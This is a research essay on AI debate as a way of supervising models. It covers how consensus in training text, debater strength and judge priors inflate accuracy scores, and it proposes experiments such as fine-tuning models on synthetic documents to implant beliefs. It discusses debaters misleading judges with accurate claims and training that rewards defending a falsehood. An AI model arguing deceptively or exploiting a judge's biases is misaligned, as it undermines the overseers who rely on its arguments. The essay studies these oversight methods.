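A stronger side can make the judge more accurate even if the debaters never answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed this with questions about hidden stories. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained to give realistic probabilities. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

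| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who may be right or wrong | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Averaging helps because it lets the judge use the difference in strength between the two consultants, even though neither says anything new. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the right answer after hearing the case for it. In a separate session, it hears the case for the wrong answer and is 60% confident in that, which leaves 40% for the right one. In single consultancy, the judge gets one of these sessions right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. In ensembled consultancy, its average confidence in the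 right answer is (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, so it chooses correctly.

Arnesen and colleagues attribute a sizeable part of debate's advantage over single consultancy to unequal evidence of this kind. Averaging raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also corrects for a judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, so unequal evidence may not account for the whole rise. Putting the two cases side by side added another 3 points. The last 2 points could come from the debaters' replies or from training, since the debaters and consultants had practised for different tasks. Rebuttal probably did little, because one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, were just as accurate as two-turn debates.

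Averaging also favors the stronger side when that side is wrong. If the judge is 80% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the case for it, and 60% confident in the right answer after hearing the case for that one, its average confidence in the right answer is (20% + 60%)/2, or 40%, so it chooses the wrong answer. Single consultancy is 50% accurate in both examples, while ensembled consultancy is 100% accurate in the first and 0% accurate in the second.

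Debate also lets the judge compare the two cases, so a stronger side should affect its results too. If the answer labelled correct is easier to argue for, whatever the reason, debate will look better in comparisons with single consultancy on contested claims. This could account for some of the 10-point gap in the COVID-19 study.

### What share can we attribute to the stronger side?

No experiment has measured how much accuracy comes from the majority view in the training text. But the COVID-19 results allow a rough division between what the judges already thought and what the debates added. The judges' initial accuracy of 63.2% is equivalent to a lead of 94 Elo points for the right answer, and their final accuracy of 70.1% is equivalent to a lead of 148. The debates therefore added about 54 points, or a little over a third of the final lead.

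Those 54 points combine every influence on the debates, including the true evidence, the supplied sources, what GPT-4o had learned in training and any reluctance to defend a falsehood. The effect of training text alone could be larger than 54 points, because other influences may have worked against it. For example, the total would still be 54 if the training text gave the right side 80 points and clever but misleading arguments gave the wrong side 26.

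The consultancies might seem to offer a way to separate a stronger side from the effect of having an opponent. Arguing for the right answer was worth 37 points more than arguing for the wrong one. If the two effects simply offset each other in a debate, this would explain most of the 54 points. But the match breaks down when we separate the judges by their views:

| Judges | Advantage of the right answer in consultancy | Gain from debate |
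|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | −33 points | 55 points |
| Sceptical | 108 points | 54 points |

For mainstream judges, the wrong answer was slightly stronger in consultancy, but debate moved them towards the right one. An opponent may have exposed weaknesses that these judges missed on their own. The mismatch may also mean little, because the figures are imprecise and the debate judges were a selected group.

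The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study gained more, the equivalent of 114 points, on questions where consultants for the true side had no apparent advantage. This suggests that hearing both sides helps, but the comparison is again between small groups of different people.

Neither team counted how much of the training text supported each answer. The closest evidence is a remark by Rahman and colleagues about how easy it was to find factual sources, but they did not report whether the debates went differently on the claims where misinformation was also easy to find.

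## What happens when the consensus is wrong?

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from questions whose accepted answer was probably right. They do not show how a debate about stomach ulcers would have gone in the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stress and acid. A simple model shows how different the results can be when the accepted answer is wrong.

### A model of the judge's choice

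The model is only an illustration, with convenient numbers instead of measured ones. The pull of truth, t, is how strongly the evidence in the debate moves the judge towards the true answer. The other two quantities are the debaters' strength asymmetry, a, and the judge's prior, b, both positive when they favour the consensus. The log-odds that the judge picks the consensus side are

t + a + b, when the consensus is right

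−t + a + b, when the consensus is wrong

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points.

Suppose t is 0.5 and a + b is 1. When the consensus is right, the log-odds in its favour are 1.5, and the judge picks it 82% of the time. When the consensus is wrong, the log-odds in its favour are still 0.5, so the judge picks it 62% of the time. The judge is then right only 38% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though the evidence in the debate favours the truth as much as before. If a + b were 0, the judge would be right 62% of the time in both cases. In general, the judge picks a mistaken consensus more than half the time whenever a + b is greater than t.

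The COVID-19 debates give a rough idea of real values. The judges' starting accuracy of 63.2% corresponds to a b of about 0.54, and the debates added about 0.31 for t and a together. Even if all of the 0.31 was t, judges who leaned as strongly towards a mistaken consensus would usually have kept believing it.

In the model, a and b are the same whether or not the consensus is right. But a mistaken consensus may have more critics, who give the dissenting side better material and make the judge less sure. t may also be smaller, because specialists are often wrong when the evidence against them is hard to get. Before a crucial discovery, most of the available evidence may even support the wrong answer. In that case t is negative, and removing a and b would not lead the judge to the right answer.

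### Why accuracy scores hide the failure

On questions where the consensus is right, only the sum t + a + b affects the verdict. Three very different judges could all score 82% on them. The last two columns of this table show what happens if they also judge some questions on which the consensus is wrong, and these make up 5% of the total:

| t | a + b | Accuracy when consensus is right | Accuracy when consensus is wrong | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
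|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% | 81.8% | 78.6% |

Measured accuracy counts the consensus answer as correct on every question. In the middle row it is 0.95 × 0.818 + 0.05 × 0.622, or 80.8%. True accuracy is 0.95 × 0.818 + 0.05 × 0.378, or 79.6%. An experimenter would see a respectable figure, only about a point too high, with no sign that the judge usually picks the wrong answer when the consensus is wrong.

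The score also ranks the judges in the wrong order. The judge in the bottom row scores highest even though it gains nothing from the debate, while the judge in the top row follows the evidence and loses marks each time it correctly rejects a mistaken label. The differences are small, but a researcher who used this score to choose between debate formats would pick the worst one.

Training on the verdicts would make matters worse. In the 2018 proposal, each debater states its own answer and earns a reward for winning. If the consensus is wrong, a debater with the judge in the middle row wins 62% of the time by defending the error and 38% of the time by defending the truth, so training would push it towards the error.

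### The case for leaning towards the consensus

The consensus is usually right, and a judge who gives it weight will usually benefit. In the example with 5% of labels wrong, a lean of one unit raises true accuracy from 62.2% to 79.6%. It would still help if the consensus were much less reliable. If q is the share of questions on which the consensus is right, the lean breaks even when

0.818q + 0.378(1 − q) = 0.622

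which gives a q of about 56%. Someone who knows little about vaccines has good reason to start from what immunologists think. If specialists are right 95% of the time, a careful judge should start with log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, in their favour. By that standard a lean of one unit is too timid.

As an argument about average accuracy, however, this defence makes the debate unnecessary, because a judge who ignored the debaters and always picked the consensus would be right 95% of the time. People who hold a debate usually doubt the expert view, cannot find out what it is, or want to know whether it survives criticism. On questions where they doubt the consensus, it is probably wrong more than 5% of the time. If it is wrong on 30% of these questions, the judge in the middle row has a measured accuracy of 75.9% and a true accuracy of 68.6%. Always picking the consensus would be slightly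 more accurate, at 70%.

The defence also justifies b better than it justifies a. A judge who knows that a view is popular among specialists can decide how much weight to give that fact. But when one debater argues better because its view is more common in the training text, its evidence looks stronger to the judge, who has no obvious reason to discount it.

### Counting the same opinion twice

If the debaters and the judge have all learned from the same literature, its majority view can influence the verdict twice, through the debaters' arguments and through the judge's prior. Suppose a judge in the 1980s has read widely and thinks stress is four times as likely as a bacterium to be the cause of most ulcers, which is a prior of 80%. The clinical observations are six times as probable if the bacterium is the cause. Multiplying the odds gives stress 4 × 1/6, or 0.67 to one, which is a probability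 of 40%, so the judge should pick the bacterium.

The debaters learned from the same literature, and the one defending stress has far more polished arguments. Suppose this makes the exchange look four times as favourable to stress as the observations warrant. The judge now thinks the evidence favours the bacterium by only 1.5 to one. With prior odds of four to one for stress, the judge gets 4 × 1/1.5, or 2.67 to one, for stress, a probability of 73%. The judge picks the wrong answer because the debaters' arguments already reflected the prior, and relying on them unknowingly applied it a second time.

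When the observations favour stress by six to one, double counting does not change the verdict. The judge should be 96% confident in stress but ends up 99% confident, and a score based on verdicts does not record this slight overconfidence. Double counting changes the verdict only when the evidence against the consensus is strong but not overwhelming. In this example, evidence of more than four to one should overturn the consensus, but after double counting it takes more than 16 to one.

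This objection is weaker when the judge has no opinion on the subject, because the majority view then enters only once, through the debaters' advantage in arguing for it. That advantage might even help, as a crude substitute for asking specialists. But if the judge then looks up the expert view to confirm the verdict and treats the agreement as independent support, the judge counts the majority view twice.

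The worst case is an AI judge trained on much the same text as the debaters, and choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences, and found that the models' ideas converged. They attribute this partly to training on human preferences, because raters tend to reward familiar answers that match their existing beliefs. Similar hypotheses do not prove that the models have similar priors on every disputed question, but they make it risky to treat a second company's model as an independent judge.

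### When the data contradict expectation

The double-counting argument holds only if a model's expectations can outweigh the evidence it is given. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this with puzzles that let them change what a model expected without changing the logical evidence.

Each puzzle concerned 12 laboratories. A copying accident had swapped increases and decreases in some laboratories' records, and the model had to work out which ones. Pairs of laboratories had run the same experiment. If their results went in the same direction, either both sets of records were reversed or neither was, and if the results went in opposite directions, exactly one set was reversed. Each puzzle had 22 of these comparisons, and the prompt also said whether the records of two particular laboratories were reversed, which made 24 constraints.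 One answer satisfied 23 of them, a rival satisfied 22, and every other answer satisfied 21 or fewer.

In one version, the rival answer fitted expected biology better than the best-supported answer did, matching it on 15 to 21 more of the 44 laboratory reports. To make a neutral version, the researchers reversed both reports of selected experiments. For example, two laboratories that had both found less activity in an immune gene now both found more. The paired reports still agreed with each other, so the logical constraint stayed the same, but neither answer now fitted the biology noticeably better than the other.

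Six models each tried 48 puzzles in every version. The figures are the shares on which they found the best-supported answer:

| Model | Constraints stated directly | Reports, with biology favouring the rival | Reports, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% |
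| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the rival 71% of the time when biology favoured it and 2% of the time in the neutral version. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was not statistically significant. If we count only the two leading answers, expectation shifted Sol's log-odds by about 0.7 and Opus 5's by about 4.6. The Opus 5 figure is very imprecise because the model chose the rival only once in the neutral version. Expectation had a weaker effect than the evidence on Sol and a stronger effect than the evidence on Opus 5.

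Opus 5 may have been reasonable. The two answers differed by a single constraint, and a biologist might think one extra copying mistake more likely than 15 surprising results. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is better science. But the instructions allowed for only one inconsistent comparison, and the rival answer conflicted with two constraints. The reports were also artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped develop the experiments, supplied the expected results, and biologists did not independently check them.

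The researchers also found a simple remedy. When they asked Opus 5 to put the evidence into a formal structure before answering, it found the best-supported answer in 44% of cases. When they added one sentence explaining that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment, the figure rose to 92%. Opus 5 could evidently reach the unexpected answer once it knew which reports to compare. In a debate, the opponent could supply that sentence, which is a reason to expect debate to help correct a mistaken expectation if the opponent does not share it and notices the comparison.

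### Five-fold symmetry

A real discovery can be a harder case, because the dissenting side may have to challenge an unstated assumption. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, meaning it looks the same after a fifth of a turn. Bisht and colleagues use this case to argue that a model trained on the published literature takes a field's consensus as its prior and would probably have discarded the observation as an error.

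The consensus side could have cited a theorem. A rotation by an angle θ can leave a repeating lattice unchanged only if 2 cos θ is an integer. Half, third, quarter and sixth turns meet this condition. For a fifth of a turn, 2 cos 72° is about 0.62, so no repeating crystal can have that symmetry. Crystallographers could also argue that several normal crystals had grown together at angles and produced a misleading pattern.

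The theorem was correct, but scientists had wrongly assumed that every ordered solid repeats at regular intervals. Shechtman's alloy was a quasicrystal, whose atoms follow an ordered pattern that never repeats exactly. The dissenting debater would have had to accept the theorem but argue that it didn't apply, with one strange photograph as evidence. Other scientists were hostile to Shechtman for years, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the observation.

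Bisht and colleagues did not test a model on the quasicrystal case, and a fair test would now be difficult because current models have read about quasicrystals. They cite experiments by Ding and Li (2025) in which language models working in simulated laboratories could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Published papers usually give the final conclusion and leave out the failed attempts and changes of mind, so the training text may contain few examples of researchers abandoning a hypothesis. But human crystallographers also resisted Shechtman's result, so the case shows how a consensus can survive contrary evidence but gives no reason by itself to think that models would do worse than people.

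### An algorithm that was not supposed to exist

An example from mathematics shows that a model can go against the majority view in its training text. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred results from an internal model, including an algorithm that multiplies two integers of n binary digits in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The method taught at school takes about n² steps. For two numbers with a million binary digits each, n² is about a trillion, while n log n is about 20 million.

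Mathematicians had been wrong about multiplication before. They had long believed the school method was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough, and half a century later Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists thought no faster method was possible.

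The new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^(−182). The saving is far too small to matter in practice, but any saving of this form refutes the belief that n log n was optimal. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, David Harvey (2026), one of the two mathematicians who had reached n log n, wrote that most of the other extraordinary results in the release were at least "supposed to be true", but that this one was not.

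Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes another result from the same release, in quantum computing, as the opposite of what most people in the field expected. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists counterexamples to several conjectures in combinatorics. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n raised to this exponent. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in that answer over several decades.

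The training text presumably contained these opinions, so a model can find a proof that refutes a majority view it was trained on. But the text also contained the multiplication algorithm that Harvey and van der Hoeven published, which the new algorithm builds on directly. Researchers had also written only that n log n was probably optimal and that nobody had proved it, whereas a medical textbook of the 1970s would have stated the cause of ulcers as a fact.

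These results are limited evidence about debate. Nobody has reported what the model would have said if asked beforehand whether a faster algorithm existed. A model can search for a proof of a claim it considers unlikely, and it can find one without having to persuade anyone along the way. The release also includes only successes, so we can't tell from it how often the model gave up too early on a true but unpopular claim.

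The consensus side would probably have won a debate held a month earlier. The debater for n log n could have pointed out that nobody had done better in 50 years, and its opponent would have had almost nothing to say. Even Aaronson, who doubted that the matrix exponent was 2, admits he had no strong argument for a higher number. In the model, t was close to 0 until someone found the proof.

The time debaters have to work may therefore matter as much as the judge's fairness. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In most of the debate experiments, each debater wrote a few turns of 100 to 200 words. With hours to work, a debater could sometimes bring the judge a new result instead of a better version of a known argument.

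### Does a checkable proof remove the problem?

Harvey was in much the same position as a judge whose prior is against the claim. After two weeks of hard work, he understood a small part of the argument and thought the result plausible, but he had not checked most of the details. He relied on explanations from Claude Fable, which considered the proof correct, and he supposed that thousands of other instances of leading models had reached the same conclusion. Fable had presumably also learned that n log n was optimal, so its acceptance of the proof suggests that a detailed argument can overcome a model's prior. But thousands of copies of a few models are not thousands of independent checks, and treating them that way would be double counting.

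Harvey wrote that a formal proof would greatly increase his confidence, though as of October 20 he knew of none for this result. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks each step of a proof, so a step that merely sounds convincing fails. In the model, a checked proof makes t very large. If t is 5 and a + b is still 1, the judge rejects a mistaken consensus 98% of the time. The judge no longer has to compare the debaters' arguments, so it matters little which debater writes better.

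The judge still has to know what the computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The line is false as written because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. No proof of it could pass, so this mistake would be noticed. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is true but weaker than the claim. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a debater could easily tell a judge that Lean had checked the paper.

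The matrix result has a small gap of this sort. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the formal version covers calculations that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, such as the real numbers. A debater could raise the gap as an objection, and the opponent could answer with Strassen's result. Debate seems well suited to settling gaps like this because the disagreement is narrow and both sides can point to the exact line they mean.

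Other gaps are harder to close. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports not having met anyone who had carefully checked the part that defines the 26 exceptional groups. A judge who could not read the definitions would have to take the debaters' word or trust the company.

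The checking program can also have faults. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Go Check Yourself, an outside group, guarded against this for the matrix result by rebuilding the whole formal proof and running it through two separately written checkers, both of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, whatever they believe about the exponent.

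Even mathematics offers less protection without a formal check. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that had no Lean code after a sign error was found. The papers had presumably looked convincing enough to publish.

### Questions that no proof can settle

Evidence in the natural sciences takes longer to collect and is harder to interpret than in mathematics. Bisht and colleagues compare a proof assistant, which accepts a proof or reports an error within seconds, with the search for better battery materials. Simulating a candidate material on a computer takes hours and measures its stability only indirectly. Making the material can take months, and a disappointing measurement could then mean either that the theory is wrong or that the sample was bad. A judge who expects the theory to be right will tend to blame the sample.

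The puzzles about the 12 laboratories show the same weakness on a small scale. Most of the models did well when the researchers stated the constraints directly, much as a computer can check a formal proof. They made mistakes when they had to decide which reports belonged together. Putting scientific evidence into a form that a machine can check requires the same kind of decision, so a mistaken expectation can cause errors before the checking begins.

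A debate can still help by identifying an observation that would settle the question. If a bacterium causes ulcers, then killing it with antibiotics should stop them coming back, which the stress theory gives no reason to expect. A dissenting debater in the early 1980s could have proposed that trial without having to win the argument first. Under the usual rules, the debater would get no credit for this, because the judge must pick an answer at the end of the debate, and a judge who leans towards stress would pick stress. A judge who could also answer "run the trial" would do better, but would have to wait for the result.

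Many historical and political questions have no such trial, so checking can cover only the parts of an argument, such as its quotations, dates and statistics. This raises t somewhat, because it removes the fabrications that a false case may depend on. But a debater can also mislead with accurate claims, as GPT-4o sometimes did when it promoted conspiracy theories. A side with more training text has more true facts to choose from, so it could pass every check and still have an advantage that the full evidence does not justify.

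## How can the imbalance be measured and corrected?

Scoring a debate against expert consensus gives one accuracy figure that combines the pull of truth (t), the debaters' strength asymmetry (a) and the judge's prior (b). Researchers need to estimate a separately before they can correct an unfair advantage. The most direct evidence would come from measuring the share of training text that supports each answer and comparing it with the win rate. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues make this comparison in their 2026 debate studies, and their reviews of earlier research mention no study that does. Four experimental designs could help fill the gap.

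### Win rates by side, with several judges

The easiest test needs no new models. Two copies of one model debate a question, and each judge answers it before and after reading the debate. The researchers report how often the consensus side wins, without averaging the two sides together. Subtracting the judge's starting log-odds from the final log-odds leaves t + a, the amount the arguments added. If the arguments cause the consensus side's advantage, judges with different starting views should move by similar amounts in the same direction. If the consensus side gains only with judges who already agreed with it, the advantage depends on the judge.

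This test needs more than one judge. When Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposite beliefs, the same debates pushed each group further towards the belief it started with. Among the copies that later sat on three-judge panels, the debates moved those with the true belief about 1.2 in log-odds towards the truth, and those with the false belief about 1.1 away from the truth. A researcher who tested only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which side argued better. The instruction to hold a belief may explain part of this, but adding b to the effect of the arguments does not describe these judges well.

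The test should also separate a debater's skill at arguing its assigned side from its willingness to do so. Carro and colleagues required each debater to follow a line of reasoning that fitted its side, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Researchers should also count concessions separately.

This test cannot separate t from a if the consensus is right on every question. Adding questions on which the consensus is wrong would make it possible to separate them, because on those questions the arguments add −t + a to the consensus side's log-odds. Suppose the consensus side gains 0.8 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Then a is half the sum, or 0.5, and t is half the difference, or 0.3. This assumes that t and a are the same for both kinds of question, which may not be true.

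### Opposite documents about an invented question

Researchers can measure the imbalance with an invented question, because it has no existing consensus and they can make the evidence for each side equal. For example, the question could be whether a parasite or salt is killing the fish in a fictional lake. The researchers write a fact sheet with equally strong observations for each cause. They then fine-tune two copies of one model on synthetic documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. Nine-tenths of model P's documents attribute the deaths to the parasite, and nine-tenths of model S's attribute them to salt. Each model debates a copy of itself, using the fact sheet, before a judge that has seen neither set of documents.

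Suppose the parasite side wins 70% of P's debates and 46% of S's, which are log-odds of 0.85 and −0.16. Their average, 0.34, shows that the parasite case was easier to argue or that the judge leaned towards it. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 0.50, is the effect of the documents, or about 88 Elo points. An unbalanced fact sheet or a biased judge would shift both log-odds by about the same amount, leaving the difference nearly unchanged.

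The researchers could repeat the experiment with majorities of 60%, 75% and 90%. If the effect grew with the size of the majority, that would be strong evidence that training text makes one side more persuasive. A precise estimate near zero, even at 90%, would be evidence against that claim, at least for text learned this way.

Varying the training documents could also show why the effect occurs. Some could state the answer without giving reasons, while others could argue for one side without reaching a conclusion. If only the documents with arguments raised the win rate, the effect would come more from the extra arguments than from the model's belief in the answer.

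Slocum and colleagues' experience suggests mixing ordinary web pages into the fine-tuning text. Without these pages, their models' unrelated answers mentioned the implanted fact. They also tested false claims about events after the model's original training, which no earlier text could contradict. But when asked directly about these events, the fine-tuned models declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50% of the time. An undated question about a fictional lake might avoid this problem.

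The main weakness is that the models learn the documents last and all at once. A real majority view is spread through pretraining and connected to many other subjects, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

### Claims settled after training ended

Researchers can also use real disputes that a trial or measurement settles after the debaters' training ends. They record what specialists expect, hold the debates without web search and wait for the result, which provides a correct answer that does not depend on expert opinion.

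The most useful questions are those on which the specialists turn out to be wrong. If the dissenting side wins more often on these than on questions where the specialists were right, the evidence is affecting the verdicts. If it wins equally rarely on both, the consensus seems to be determining them. A low win rate on the first set alone would prove less, because the evidence available at the time may have favoured the wrong answer. Researchers could check this by asking another group of judges to decide from a plain list of that evidence.

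Finding enough expert mistakes would take many questions. If specialists were wrong on 15% of 200 questions, there would be 30 useful cases. With one debate on each, a win rate of 38% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Researchers should choose the questions before they know the results. For one test, Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. These events tended to be surprising, so false versions in which they never happened seemed more plausible to the model. A debate experiment built from headlines would similarly contain too many cases in which experts were wrong.

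*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stated cutoff date for a model's training text can also differ from the effective one. The researchers should therefore check that neither the debaters nor an AI judge was trained on text that reveals the result.

### Debaters that have read only older text

Past reversals of consensus can be used as tests without waiting for a dispute to be settled, but current models were trained on text that reveals how those disputes ended. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning a modern model on old books has the same problem. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, does not count models fine-tuned this way as having a real cutoff.

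Several teams have now trained models from scratch on old text. The largest listed here is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe as a "vintage" language model. Luo and colleagues built another, TypewriterLM, and compared it with several others on school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Score on easier science questions |
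|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Another family, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a set of historical Polish models, lists two families suited to more recent reversals: ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. The ulcer dispute falls between these groups, because training text that ended in 1946 would contain too little of the later research, and text that ended in 1999 would contain the answer.

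Continental drift would suit Talkie better. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Two copies of Talkie could debate his proposal using a fact sheet of evidence known in 1930, such as matching fossils on either side of the Atlantic and the lack of any known force strong enough to move a continent. If the side defending fixed continents won more often than judges thought the fact sheet alone justified, that would suggest a strength asymmetry.

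The experiment would also need dissenting ideas that turned out to be wrong, such as the claim that intelligent beings had built canals on Mars. Otherwise, a model that argued every unpopular idea well would appear to be good at finding the truth. Choosing a judge is also difficult, because a modern judge already knows that continents move and a second copy of Talkie would have learned from the same text as the debaters. Researchers would need to use both and compare each judge's verdicts before and after the debate.

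The historical models have two weaknesses. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, so some later information must have leaked into its training. They also say that using modern models' feedback to teach a historical model to converse brings in modern language and behaviour. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers made of words from old documents and a short list of common function words.

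The second weakness is the historical model's lower skill. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, and based the main task on short predictions partly because Talkie is less able to stay coherent in a long conversation. They add that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Comparing a historical debater with a modern one would therefore mix the effects of older knowledge with those of weaker ability. Comparing the two sides argued by the same historical model avoids part of this problem, but a weak model might argue both sides too badly to reveal a difference.

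Neither Luo and colleagues nor Yakura and colleagues held debates between historical models. *Can a language model discover heliocentrism* describes a related experiment with a small model trained mainly on medieval and ancient texts. The author had it continue prompts and used another model to classify the continuations as geocentric or heliocentric. This could show the model's default view, but not whether it would argue better for that view.

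Researchers could also use historical models to make the missing comparison between training text and win rate. Luo and colleagues have released their model and its training resources, so researchers could count the documents on each side of many old disputes and test whether a larger majority predicts more wins when the evidence in each debate is held constant.

### A score for rewarding truth over deception

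*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare methods of supervision. It gives the example of a judge who believes whatever a model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no supervision.

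They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares a model's reward for arguing for the truth with its reward for arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = ln p_true − ln p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. The trusting judge assigns a probability of 1 both times, so the ASD is 0 and the model gains nothing by being honest.

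In a simultaneous debate between identical models, p_false is 1 − p_true, and the ASD equals the log-odds of the true answer. If the consensus is right, these log-odds equal t + a + b, so the score does not separate the three influences. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also calculate the score for a judge who answers alone, which gives b. Subtracting b leaves t + a, as in the test of win rates by side.

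They tried the measure on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge alone. They warn that methods that do well in such tests may do well only where the correct answers are available.

Errors in the labels also distort the ASD. If the label comes from a mistaken consensus, p_true and p_false change places and the score changes sign. For the earlier judge, with a t of 0.5 and an a + b of 1, the real ASD on such a question is −0.5, so the debate rewards the false answer, but the measured ASD is +0.5. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the average measured score is 1.45 and the real one is 1.40. The difference is so small that the average would hide the failure as effectively as an ordinary accuracy score does.

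### Changing the rules of the debate

Swapping sides evens out differences between the debaters, but the consensus position keeps its advantage. Researchers could instead handicap the consensus side by subtracting an estimate of its unfair lead or giving its debater fewer words. In the earlier example, where t is 0.5, subtracting exactly 1 for a + b would remove the unfair lead and leave the real evidence. But researchers who test only questions with a correct consensus can measure only the total lead of 1.5, and subtracting all of it would cancel the real evidence too. The judge would then be right 50% of the time when the consensus is right and 73% when it is wrong. With 5% of consensus answers wrong, overall accuracy would fall from 79.6% to 51.2%. Even the exact handicap would lower it to 62.2%, because leaning towards the consensus usually helps. A handicap therefore makes most sense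 when the purpose of the debate is to test the consensus.

In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, limits of 50 to 150 words stopped critics from winning through length alone. The researchers had the correct answers to the mathematics problems, so they could see that many of the critics' wins were undeserved. On a contested claim, they would not have known whether the longer argument was padded or had more evidence. They warn that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

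Giving both sides sources can make up for gaps in the training text, as news summaries did in the conversations about recent shootings. But this works only if dissenting sources exist, and in 1982 a debater defending quasicrystals would have had almost none. Equal numbers of sources can also mislead. A reader who sees five papers on each side may think a field is evenly divided when 50 similar studies support one side and only those five support the other.

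Accuracy rules favour whatever the model treats as true. An instruction to use only accurate claims weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories, which was useful because the theories were nearly always false. But if a model had been trained on a mistaken doctrine, the same instruction would weaken its arguments for the correct dissenting view. Under such a rule, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false facts would probably argue more strongly for those facts than against them. Software that checks quotations against their sources avoids this problem, but it cannot check a claim that has no source.

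Using more judges helps if their mistakes differ. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of human judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Neither voting method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, nor did increasing the panel from three to seven.

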